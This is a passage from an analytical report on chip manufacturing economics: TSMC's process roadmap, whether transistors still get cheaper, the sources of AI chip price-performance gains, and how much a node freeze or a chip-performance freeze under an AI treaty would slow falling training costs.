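TSMC plans two further processes for 2029. A13 will shrink every dimension of A14 by about 3%, which saves about 6% of the area. A12 will combine A14's smaller transistors with a second generation of backside power, for AI and other high-performance chips. TSMC has published no figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. TSMC now plans to introduce a new process every year for phones and personal computers, but only every two years for AI chips.

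Chip printing is also getting finer. Fabs print circuit patterns with light, and the width of the finest line they can print is proportional to the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. ASML's newest machines, known as high-NA, raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 at the same wavelength. In principle, they can print lines 40% finer in a single exposure, which would fit 2.8 times as many features into the same area.

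Intel plans to use high-NA machines for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028. TSMC intends to wait until 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. Zhang calls the machines "very, very expensive" and says TSMC keeps finding ways to shrink without them. TSMC plans to make A14, A13 and A12 on existing machines, which suggests that printing resolution isn't the main limit on density. If so, high-NA will raise density by much less than 2.8 times.

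A larger change would be to stack the two complementary kinds of transistor used in logic circuits, which currently sit side by side. The stacked design is called a complementary transistor, or CFET. *TSMC A16 Process Technology Wiki* (Nenni, 2025) lists CFET processes among the possible successors to A16. TSMC's annual report mentions "3D transistors" only as exploratory research for nodes beyond A14 and gives no date.

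At best, stacking would halve the area of both logic and SRAM, because SRAM cells also use both kinds of transistor. The analog circuits would stay the same size, so TSMC's mixed chip would shrink to 60% of its current area and become 1.67 times denser. Real chips would gain less, because wires still have to reach the lower transistors and heat from those transistors would be harder to remove. But the full gain would equal seven or eight years of progress at the recent rate. A node freeze that began just before stacking was ready would therefore block far more progress than you would expect from the last few nodes.

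## Are transistors still getting cheaper?

New process nodes no longer make transistors much cheaper. For decades the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year. TSMC's 3 nm process probably lowered it by only 4 to 12% in total compared with 5 nm, and its 2 nm process may have raised it. Chip designers still move to new nodes for lower power use and more transistors on each chip, the main benefits that a node freeze would take away.

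### Working out the cost

Fabs process silicon in round wafers, which on modern nodes are 300 millimetres across, and then cut the wafers into chips. The cost of each transistor is:

*cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (usable area × transistors per unit area × yield)*

The usable area leaves out the incomplete chips around the wafer's edge, and yield is the share of complete chips that work.

3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* describes a model of a hypothetical 5 nm chip with 90.7 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, made on wafers that sell for nearly $17,000. About 89 such chips fit on a wafer. If they all worked, each would cost about $190, or $2.10 per billion transistors. If only 80% worked, the cost would be about $2.60 per billion transistors.

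A new node makes transistors cheaper only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer. Suppose density rises by 15% and the wafer price by 50%. The cost per transistor then rises by about 30% (1.5 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.3). If yield is also lower at first, say 70% instead of 80%, the increase is nearly 50%. Yields usually improve as a fab gains experience, so the cost per transistor depends on when you measure it as well as on the node.

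### How the cost used to fall

According to Flamm, transistors historically got cheaper because each new node halved their area, while the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose only slowly. Newer nodes needed more expensive processing, but chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each step over more silicon.

Until the mid-1990s a new node arrived about every three years, and halving the cost of a transistor every three years means a fall of 21% a year. Nodes then began to arrive every two years, which raised the annual fall to almost 30%. After a decade, a transistor costs about 10% of what it did at the start at the slower rate, and about 3% at the faster one.

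Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers around 2002. They expected to move again at the 22 nm node, from 300 to 450 millimetres, but never did. By Intel's figures, processing a given area of silicon cost about 2.5 times as much at 14 nm in 2014 as at 130 nm in 2002.

Selling prices also stopped falling as fast. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, fell by about 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then stayed roughly flat until 2016. An official US index of microprocessor prices fell by nearly 50% a year in the early 2000s but by only 3% a year from 2011 to 2015.

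The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel disputed that the decline in processor prices had slowed. They suspected that Intel had stopped cutting its list prices and was discounting older models instead. Looking only at new models, they found that prices adjusted for performance were still falling by about 40% a year. Flamm tested the discount explanation using retail prices for 163 Intel processors. A change in discounts after 2006 should have altered the relation between retail and list prices, but Flamm found no such change. This makes a general change in pricing less likely, though it can't rule out secret discounts for the largest computer makers.

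### The claim that the fall ended at 28 nm

In *28 nm*, Or-Bach (2014) called the 28 nm node the last of Moore's law. Or-Bach argued that chipmakers could still make transistors smaller but not cheaper, and that in most cases the same chip would cost more on a newer node. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways of stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them, and so had a commercial interest in the claim.

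Flamm lists the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the companies that also complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Samsung's head of marketing for contract chipmaking said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm. Nvidia and AMD also skipped the 20 nm node for graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years, which is stronger evidence than complaints about a supplier's prices.

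Milind Shah of Google revived the claim in a short course at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting, an annual engineering conference. Shah's benchmark was a 30% fall in cost per generation. Or-Bach later reported that this decline had "stalled at 28 nm". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah plotted the cost of 100 million logic gates (small circuits of several transistors each) at each node, relative to the cost at 28 nm. In the plot, later nodes cost the same as 28 nm or slightly more.

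Dividing by the 28 nm cost removes the dollar amounts, so nobody can check the wafer prices behind the chart. The result also depends on which 28 nm price Shah used, because a wafer from a new production line in 2012 could cost much more than one from the same line ten years later.

### Objections to the claim

Greg Yeric of Arm had questioned the evidence at the same conference in 2015. According to McLellan's account of the talk in *Moore's Law at 50* (2016), Yeric traced all the pessimistic charts then in circulation to a single model-based report by the consultancy IBS. Foundries, which make chips for other firms, don't publish price lists. Yeric added that people who predicted the end of Moore's law had often put too much weight on early data from new nodes, before yields improved.

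Yeric also showed that the trend depends on how many chips a company sells. Transistors kept getting cheaper at newer nodes for a chip that sold 100 million units, but their cost fell much less for one that sold 300,000. Much of the difference comes from masks, the stencils a fab uses to print each layer of a chip. Flamm cites estimates of $10 million to $18 million for a set of masks at 14 nm, against $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm. Over 5,000 wafers, the 14 nm set adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer to Flamm's estimated processing cost of $6,200 to $10,000. Over 100,000 wafers, it adds less than $200 per wafer. AI chips that sell in the millions are therefore closer to Yeric's high-volume case.

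Intel rejected the claim. Holt (2016), who ran Intel's manufacturing, conceded in *Moore's Law* that the cost per unit area was rising faster than before. But he said that density had also risen unusually fast, so the cost per transistor was still falling along its old trend.

Intel's figures make it hard to tell whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Flamm compares two charts that the company showed investors. In the 2012 chart, a transistor at 22 nm cost 11% as much as one at 90 nm, and the decline in cost slowed after 2007. In the 2015 chart, the 22 nm transistor cost 26% as much, and the decline sped up at 14 nm. Flamm suspects that Intel had stopped counting the transistors on real chips and started calculating a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space that complex wiring takes up.

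A comparison with 28 nm can also make newer nodes look worse than they are. Chipmakers usually spread the cost of fab equipment over four or five years, according to EmbeddedRelated. After that, they can sell wafers for less and still make a profit. Part of the difference between today's prices for a ten-year-old node and a new one therefore comes from the age of the equipment.

PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* compares two Nvidia graphics chips, the GK104 from 2012, with 3.5 billion transistors, and the recent AD104, with 35 billion. Both measure about 294 square millimetres, but the GK104 is a 28 nm chip and the AD104 uses a version of TSMC's 5 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gives rumoured wafer prices of $3,000 for 28 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm. At those prices, the AD104 would have ten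 times as many transistors for 5.3 times the price, so each transistor would cost roughly half as much.

If those prices are roughly right, the cost per transistor kept falling after 28 nm. But if it halved between 2012 and 2020, it fell by only about 8% a year, less than half the slowest historical rate. Shah, whose employer buys chips in large numbers, may also have had better data than the rumours.

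### Cost, price and the final buyer

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up what a foundry spends to make a wafer, what it charges the company that designed the chip, and what that company charges for the finished product.

Retail prices are weak evidence of what a transistor costs. PC Gamer doubts that transistor costs have been flat because Intel's top desktop processors now have over ten times as many transistors as a decade earlier and cost no more. It argues that these processors would cost several thousand dollars if transistors were no cheaper. That would follow only if silicon made up most of the price. At $3,000 a wafer, the silicon in a GK104 graphics chip cost about $15 before accounting for defects, and the cards that used it sold for hundreds of dollars. Ten times as many transistors at the same cost each would have added about $135.

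Foundries can also change what they charge for an existing process. In July 2026, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise its base prices for advanced nodes by 5 to 10% in 2027. Customers who wanted more capacity for high-performance chips than they had ordered would pay another 10 to 15%. The increase would also apply to older nodes, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. By November, Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notices of higher prices, with increases of up to 20% according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

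A 10% price rise on an existing node makes its transistors 10% more expensive for chip designers. TSMC reportedly cited rising costs as well as strong demand, so the increase may not all be profit. The foundry's price matters more to AI developers than its costs do, though they also pay the chip designer's margin.

### From 5 nm to A16

TSMC doesn't comment on its wafer prices, and large customers such as Apple probably pay less than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the supply of AI chip components, uses $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, with a likely range of $17,000 to $22,000 for 3 nm. TSMC does disclose its revenue from each node, so Epoch AI cross-checks the 3 nm price by dividing 2025 revenue from that node by an outside estimate of the wafers shipped. The result is $21,000 to $23,000 per wafer.

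Other reports give different figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* puts the price of a 3 nm wafer 25% above that of a 5 nm wafer. For N2, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives a price of at least $30,000, but TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a much smaller increase. The table combines these prices with the density gains that TSMC advertises for N2 and A16, and with the 30% density gain from 5 nm to 3 nm given in SiliconExpert's *TSMC's New 3nm Chip Wafers Priced at $20,000*. Every row is an estimate that assumes constant yield.

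| Step | Source of wafer price | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3 | Epoch AI | +14% | × 1.3 | −12% |
| N5 to N3 | Tom's Hardware | +25% | × 1.3 | −4% |
| N3 to N2 | TrendForce | +10 to 20% | × 1.15 | −4 to +4% |
| N3 to N2 | Tom's Hardware, from $20,000 | +50% | × 1.15 | +30% |
| N2 to A16 | Tom's Hardware | +50% | × 1.07 to 1.10 | +36 to 40% |

Whether transistors are cheaper on N2 depends on which rumoured wafer price is right. An increase of 10 to 20% would leave the cost per transistor about the same, while $30,000 a wafer would match the earlier example of a 30% rise.

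The A16 price is even less certain, because the newspaper report behind it gave $45,000 for nodes more advanced than 2 nm and didn't name A16. If N2 wafers cost $22,000 to $24,000, $45,000 would be about double, which seems a lot for a process with the same transistor spacings. However, A16 is at most 10% denser than N2P, so any price increase above 10% makes its transistors more expensive. The extra steps for backside power will probably raise the price by more than that.

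For large AI chips, the more recent *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, with a plausible range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. In this model, the cost stayed nearly flat until N3E and then rose at N2 and A16. The N5 figure is about twice the $2.60 in the earlier example. That makes sense because real AI chips are often larger, so defects ruin a larger share of them, and designers can't pack transistors at the theoretical maximum density.

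Bajarin is more confident about the direction than the exact amounts, and his model is proprietary. Multiplying the higher rumoured figures in the table gives a rise of only 55 to 75% from N5 to A16, so the rest of his doubling must come from other assumptions, such as lower yields. A cautious reading is that the cost per transistor has been roughly flat from N5 to N2 and will rise with A16.

### Why designers move anyway

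A more expensive transistor can still pay for itself by using less electricity. Suppose a chip of the largest size a fab can print uses 700 watts. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer, so at $20,000 a wafer and a 60% yield, each working chip costs about $560 on N3. At the higher rumoured price for N2, the same circuits would cost about $170 more but use 25 to 30% less power. If the chip ran constantly for five years and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would save $610 to $740 in electricity.

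The saving is worth even more where power is scarce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year, reaching about 300 megawatts for xAI's Colossus. Performance per watt rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. An operator who can't get more power can still do more computing by installing these chips.

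Older chips can become uneconomic because of their energy use, even if they cost little to buy. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the energy used by older AI chips would raise a project's total cost at least tenfold. Neighbouring nodes differ by much less than that today.

Density matters because chips have a maximum size. The machines that print circuit patterns expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and Or-Bach notes that leading processors have already reached this limit. Designers can fit more transistors on a single piece of silicon that size only by packing them more densely. They can also join several pieces in one package, as Nvidia does with Rubin, but such designs tend to use more power. Tom's Hardware also describes advanced packaging as expensive and as hard to obtain as manufacturing capacity on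 the newest nodes.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expected many companies to stay on 5 nm processes for a long time, because a chip had to sell in ever larger volumes before 3 nm would lower its cost per transistor. It expected others to move only their logic circuits to 3 nm and leave SRAM and analog circuits on older, cheaper nodes.

AI developers will pay unusually high prices for chips. According to Bajarin, they now judge a chip by the work it does per watt and per dollar of the whole data centre, rather than by its cost per transistor. Bajarin thinks that without their demand, rising costs would have drastically slowed the development of new nodes.

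### What a node freeze would give up

If newer transistors are no cheaper than older ones, a ban on nodes beyond 3 nm would do little to keep transistors expensive. Transistors might even become cheaper under the ban, as TSMC paid off its 3 nm equipment and rivals caught up and competed on price. TSMC could keep its prices high until rivals caught up, but it can do that without a freeze too.

The ban would have a much larger effect on energy use. By TSMC's figures, its A16 process needs slightly more than half as much power as its 3 nm process N3E at the same speed, so developers restricted to 3 nm would need nearly twice as much power for the same calculations. They would also have to buy and connect more chips, because they would miss the gains in density.

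For a company operating openly, this would mean larger electricity bills and a longer wait for power connections. Someone hiding a data centre from inspectors would face a greater risk of discovery, which is one reason the MIRI agreement gives for restricting chip research. But the effect would be small for the cheapest violations. A cluster of 160 H100s could break the agreement's training limit in about ten weeks while drawing only about 110 kilowatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary commercial building even without more efficient chips.

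## Why does AI computing keep getting cheaper?

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing performance each year. New process nodes have almost stopped making transistors cheaper, but designers now get far more AI work out of each transistor, and silicon accounts for only a small part of what buyers pay. A freeze on new nodes would not block either of these sources of progress.

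### The measured trend

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 types of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold by what their buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold in larger numbers count for more. Performance means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number, so doing twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score.

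The 90% interval around the 49% estimate runs from 36% to 66%. That range includes the pace of Moore's law, which is a doubling every two years, or 41% a year.

Price-performance improved mostly in one jump. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 generation. It then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips went from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. The three years of data include only one such change of generation, so the estimated growth rate depends a lot on how you fit the trend. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

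Epoch AI's prices are also not fully comparable across chips. For the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the kind of margin that Nvidia's customers pay. That is partly why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But this difference doesn't explain the trend, because performance per dollar grew by about 46% a year between the first and last quarters for the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately.

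Older estimates are lower. In 2022 Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general, or 33% a year, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or 40%. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) put the rate at around 30%. Epoch AI's comparison of leading data-centre chips prices each chip at an eighth of the cost of an eight-chip server, which includes hardware that the newer estimate leaves out. Some long-run series, such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), count only 32-bit arithmetic and so miss most of the gains from specialising in AI. A reasonable summary is 30 to 50% a year, compared with roughly 10% from new nodes for a chip of fixed size and power.

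### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the increase in single Nvidia chips' speed at inference, the running of a finished AI model, into factors that multiply together. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) found a thousandfold gain over ten years. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) included Blackwell and found a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years.

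| Source of gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | × 16 | × 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | × 12.5 | × 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | × 2.5 | × 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | × 2 | × 2 |
| Larger dies (pieces of silicon) | not counted | × 2 |
| **Product** | **× 1,000** | **× 4,800** |

*Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's summary of the talk for Nvidia, confirms that the move from 28 nm to 5 nm contributed only a factor of 2.5 to the thousandfold gain.

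The thousandfold figure compares different kinds of work. The K20X of 2012 did 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The H100 does 4,000 trillion a second, but on 8-bit numbers, and only if it can skip half of them because they are zeros. The gain is about 127-fold on Epoch AI's measure, which adjusts for the length of the numbers and excludes the speedup from skipping zeros.

The factor of 2.5 also probably understates what new nodes made possible. The 28 nm design used in the K20X had 7.1 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many. Dally's slides don't show how the factor was derived, and it may count only the energy that smaller transistors save. But the other gains depended on new nodes too, because thousands of extra multiplying circuits had to fit on the chip. A node freeze in 2012 would therefore have reduced the gains in AI computing by more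 than a factor of 2.5.

Some of the gain in speed came from using more power. Dally puts the twelve-year improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the improvement in speed, so the newest chip uses about four times as much power as the oldest.

### Shorter numbers

A multiplying circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers therefore removes about three-quarters of the work. Dally reports that in an old 45 nm process, a 32-bit multiplier for numbers with a fractional part takes up 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules, while a 16-bit one takes up 1,640 square micrometres and uses 1.1 picojoules. This may be why he credits the step from 32 bits to 8 with a factor of 16 rather than four.

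Shorter numbers also need less memory and wiring. Fetching 32 bits from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much energy as multiplying 32-bit numbers, and moving half as many bits takes about half the energy.

Using fewer bits increases rounding error. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If those are whole numbers, the chip has to store 1.5 as either 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Designers can reduce the worst error by spacing the values closer together where the numbers are small. In Dally's examples, one such spacing reduces it to 13%, and a logarithmic one reduces it to 9%. Neural networks can tolerate much of this error because each result adds up many products, and many of the errors cancel.

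Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-bit format called NVFP4, in which each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. The scale factor lets a block of very small numbers use the full range of 4-bit values instead of all rounding to zero. It adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. Nvidia says the results are often within about 1% of the accuracy of an 8-bit format. It recommends NVFP4 for inference, but training is usually more sensitive to low precision.

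Numerical precision can't fall much further. Chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and at most two more are possible, because a 1-bit number can only take two values. With the same shared scale factor as NVFP4, 1-bit numbers would take 1.5 bits each, a third of what NVFP4 uses, but the networks might not work at that precision.

### Matrix units and sparsity

Dally estimates that handling an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the energy of one 16-bit multiplication and addition.

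A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies two small tables of numbers in response to one instruction. The energy overhead per instruction stays about the same, but the energy spent on arithmetic rises to 110 picojoules or more. In Dally's best case, overhead is 16% of the arithmetic energy, so each arithmetic operation, including its share of the overhead, takes about one-eighteenth as much energy.

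Nvidia introduced matrix units with its V100 in 2017. According to Epoch AI's hardware data, the V100 does 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second with its ordinary circuits and about 120 trillion with its matrix units. The transistors and number format are the same, so the fourfold difference comes from design alone. On the H100 the difference is more than sevenfold.

This gain can't happen again, because a chip with no overhead would beat Dally's best case by only 16%. Google's chips also have little overhead left to cut in silicon area. Control circuits take up only 2% of its TPU v2, compared with 30% of a typical Intel processor core, according to Hennessy's January 2026 slides.

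Many of the numbers in a trained network hardly matter, and sparsity speeds up computing by leaving them out. In Nvidia's version, developers set two out of every four neighbouring numbers to zero, and the chip skips the zeros, which doubles its peak speed. Developers have to prepare the network first, so many programs gain nothing. Nvidia also seems to have given sparsity less priority lately. Blackwell reaches 10 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity and 20 with it, while the later Blackwell Ultra reaches 15 and 20, so sparsity now adds only a third.

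### From the P100 to the GB300

AI computing has become cheaper because chip performance has risen much faster than chip prices. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, a system built on Blackwell Ultra, costs about 5.5 times as much per chip as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, or nearly 50% a year, which is similar to the recent trend.

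The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, according to Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016). Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion on two dies. Epoch AI puts the dies of the closely related B200 at about 800 square millimetres each, and Blackwell Ultra uses the same number of transistors on the same process. The 200-fold gain then divides up as follows:

| Source of gain, P100 to GB300 | Factor |
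|---|---|
| More silicon per chip | × 2.6 |
| More transistors per unit area | × 5.2 |
| More work per transistor, in 16-bit arithmetic | × 10 |
| Further tuning for 4-bit arithmetic | × 1.5 |
| **Performance on Epoch AI's measure** | **× 200** |

Epoch AI's measure does not count the use of shorter numbers as an improvement in itself. Counting raw operations instead raises the total by another factor of four, to about 800, because the GB300 reaches its peak with 4-bit numbers and the P100 with 16-bit ones.

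Almost all the extra work per transistor comes from specialisation. According to Epoch AI's data, Blackwell Ultra is only about 8 times as fast as the P100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the matrix units, despite having nearly 14 times as many transistors. It costs 5.5 times as much, so a buyer who needs that kind of arithmetic gets about 1.5 times as much computing for the money as in 2016, an improvement of less than 5% a year.

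The factor of 5.2 gives a rough idea of what a node freeze in 2016 would have done. If Nvidia had built the same design at the P100's density and sold it for the same price, it would have been about 7 times better value than the P100 instead of 37 times. Price-performance would have grown by about 24% a year, half the actual rate. The real loss might have been larger, because some of the design improvements needed the extra room on the chip, and this comparison leaves out the energy that smaller transistors save.

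### Blackwell's jump without a new node

Smaller transistors contributed almost nothing to the jump that began in late 2024. Nvidia makes the H100 on a TSMC process called 4N and Blackwell on 4NP. 4NP is a refinement of 4N, with about 6% more performance per watt according to Lynskey's personal site, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*.

Nvidia instead used more silicon. Blackwell joins two dies, each nearly as large as a fab can print, which raises the transistor count 2.6-fold, from 80 billion to 208 billion. Its speed in 8-bit arithmetic rises 2.5-fold, from 2 petaflops to 5, so speed per transistor hardly changes. Maximum power rises from 700 watts to 1,200.

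In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell's first version, the GB200, offers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. That implies the GB200 cost only about 1.4 times as much, despite using twice as much silicon. If each piece of silicon cost the same as before, using twice as much shouldn't make computing much cheaper.

Manufacturing costs explain part of this. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware estimated that an H100 cost about $3,100 to make and a B200 about $6,000. On those figures, the B200 delivered 2.5 times the performance for 1.9 times the production cost, or about 1.3 times the performance per dollar of production cost. The rest of the 1.76-fold improvement, a factor of nearly 1.4, must have come from a smaller markup. This split is rough because all the prices and costs are estimates, but it suggests that Nvidia's pricing mattered at least as much as its engineering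 in this step.

Blackwell Ultra then raised 4-bit speed by 50% with the same number of transistors on the same process, while 8-bit speed stayed at 5 petaflops. Epoch AI's figures imply that it costs about 13% more, so its price-performance relative to the earlier version depends on the type of work. It is better value for 4-bit work but slightly worse for 8-bit work, unless the buyer needs its extra memory.

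### Margins and the memory shortage

Production cost is a small part of the price of an AI chip. In Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the cost breaks down like this:

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| The two processor dies | $900 |
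| Circuit board, power supply parts and testing | about $500 |

The Nvidia chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Its two processor dies, where nearly all transistor shrinking takes place, make up about 14% of the production cost and less than 3% of the price. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip's price would rise about 3%. If Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, the price would rise 14%. Either way, the rising cost per transistor matters much less to AI developers than it would if they bought only the dies.

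Margins, by contrast, can change the price a great deal. Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after production costs. Nvidia's overall gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, a product sells for about four times what it costs to make. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the price would fall by about half, which would benefit buyers as much as 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85%, so AI chips have more room for price cuts than the company average suggests.

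Prices can also go up. Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce in 2026, and memory is the most expensive part of a B200. If memory prices doubled, a B200 would cost 45% more to produce, and its selling price would rise by about 8% if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year. Nvidia's gross margin is slightly higher than the 73% or so that Epoch AI cited earlier, so customers seem to have paid for the cost increases so far.

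Nvidia's B200 chip, sold at its production cost, would offer about five times as much performance per dollar without any change in technology. A shortage could therefore slow the fall in the price of AI computing for a year or two even if chip designs kept improving, and cheaper memory or stronger competition could speed it up again. This makes price-performance a poor guide to whether a freeze is working. A freeze on chip output would probably raise Nvidia's margins, because buyers would compete for a limited supply, while a freeze on chip performance might lower them, because rivals would have time to copy the best permitted chip.

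### Which gains can repeat

Dally expects another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and moving data over shorter distances. Even this estimate, from someone who works for the company that sells the chips, is modest next to past growth. If price-performance rose in step with efficiency, a tenfold gain would sustain growth of 49% a year for less than six years. Hennessy is more pessimistic in his slides, where he describes the first decade of specialised chips as nearly over.

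Nvidia's Rubin chip, which brought in $20 billion in its first quarter according to Shilov, is the best evidence that the gains haven't ended. It has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell Ultra and, if Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops is accurate, does 4-bit arithmetic 3.3 times as fast. Work per transistor would then have doubled again, at least in that format. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so it doesn't show whether Rubin is also better value.

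Chipmakers can keep making chips faster for some time by adding dies. But each die costs about as much as the last, so buyers mostly get a bigger chip for more money. They do save something on servers and networking, costs that Epoch AI's chip prices don't include.

Memory may limit the gains before arithmetic does. A large language model reads an enormous number of values from memory to produce each word, and a chip that calculates faster than its memory can supply them sits idle. Blackwell Ultra reads memory 2.4 times as fast as the H100, at about 1.6 times the price. For work that depends entirely on memory speed, it therefore offers about 1.5 times the performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times on Epoch AI's measure. Moving the model from 8-bit numbers to NVFP4 would raise the 1.5 to about 2.6, but developers can make that move only once. Advanced packaging, optical links between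 chips and computing inside the memory itself could all ease the problem without a newer process node.

### What each freeze would stop

A node freeze would have allowed nearly all the changes that produced Blackwell. A chip-performance freeze would restrict much more, but how much more depends on how the treaty measures performance. Suppose it used Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits used to represent each number. A chipmaker could then replace 8-bit circuits with twice as many 4-bit ones and stay under the limit, while many AI models would run nearly twice as fast.

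| Source of gain | Size so far | Room left | Would a node freeze stop it? | Would a chip-performance freeze stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | × 5.2, P100 to GB300 | some, but slow | yes | yes |
| Less energy per operation from new nodes | perhaps × 2.5 to 3 since 2012 | moderate | yes | only if the limit covers energy use |
| Larger or paired dies | × 2.6, P100 to GB300 | more dies, at more cost | no | yes, but buyers could use more chips |
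| Matrix units and similar designs | about × 10 per transistor, P100 to GB300 | little left in instruction overhead | no | yes |
| Shorter numbers | × 4, from 16 bits to 4 | two halvings at most | no | only if the limit counts operations in every format |
| Sparsity | up to × 2 | uncertain | no | only if the limit counts skipped zeros |
| Faster memory | × 2.4, H100 to GB300 | considerable | no | only if the limit covers memory |
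| Lower margins | nearly × 1.4, H100 to GB200 | up to about × 5 | no | no |

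## How much would a freeze change if hardware gains are slow?

If AI chips stopped improving completely, the fall in training costs that would take ten years at recent rates would take about 13. Under a ban on new process nodes, it would take about 11. Both effects are small because better algorithms cut costs faster than better chips do. A hardware freeze would achieve much more if governments also restrained research on algorithms, or if that research slowed once computing power became scarce.

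### Ten years of progress in thirteen

Suppose that each year algorithmic progress divides the computation a capability needs by 3, and cheaper chips multiply the computation a dollar buys by 1.4. The cost of the capability then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. That pace is unlikely to last a decade, since the cost would fall by a factor of about 1.7 million, bringing a $100 million training run down to about $60. But hardware's share of the fall doesn't depend on how long the trend lasts.

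Under a chip-performance freeze that also kept chip prices constant, only the factor of 3 would remain. The same total fall would then take:

*10 years × log 4.2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 13 years*

If Nvidia cut its margins during the freeze, the delay would be shorter.

A node freeze would stop only part of the hardware gain, and a reasonable assumption for that part is a factor of 1.15 a year. TSMC's figures imply about 1.10 for a chip of fixed size and power, while denser transistors in Nvidia's chips contributed about 1.20 a year between 2016 and 2025. Assuming 1.15 leaves 1.4 ÷ 1.15, or about 1.22 a year, from other hardware gains. Costs would still fall 3.65-fold a year, and progress that would take ten years without a freeze would take about 11. Assuming 1.10 or 1.20 instead changes that only to 10.7 or 11.5 years.

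The effect of a freeze changes if research on algorithms slows or stops. The table shows how many years the cost of a capability would take to fall a hundredfold, for example from $100 million to $1 million.

| Algorithmic progress | No freeze | Node freeze | Chip-performance freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 times a year | 8.9 | 12.1 | 25.3 |
| None | 13.7 | 23.4 | never |

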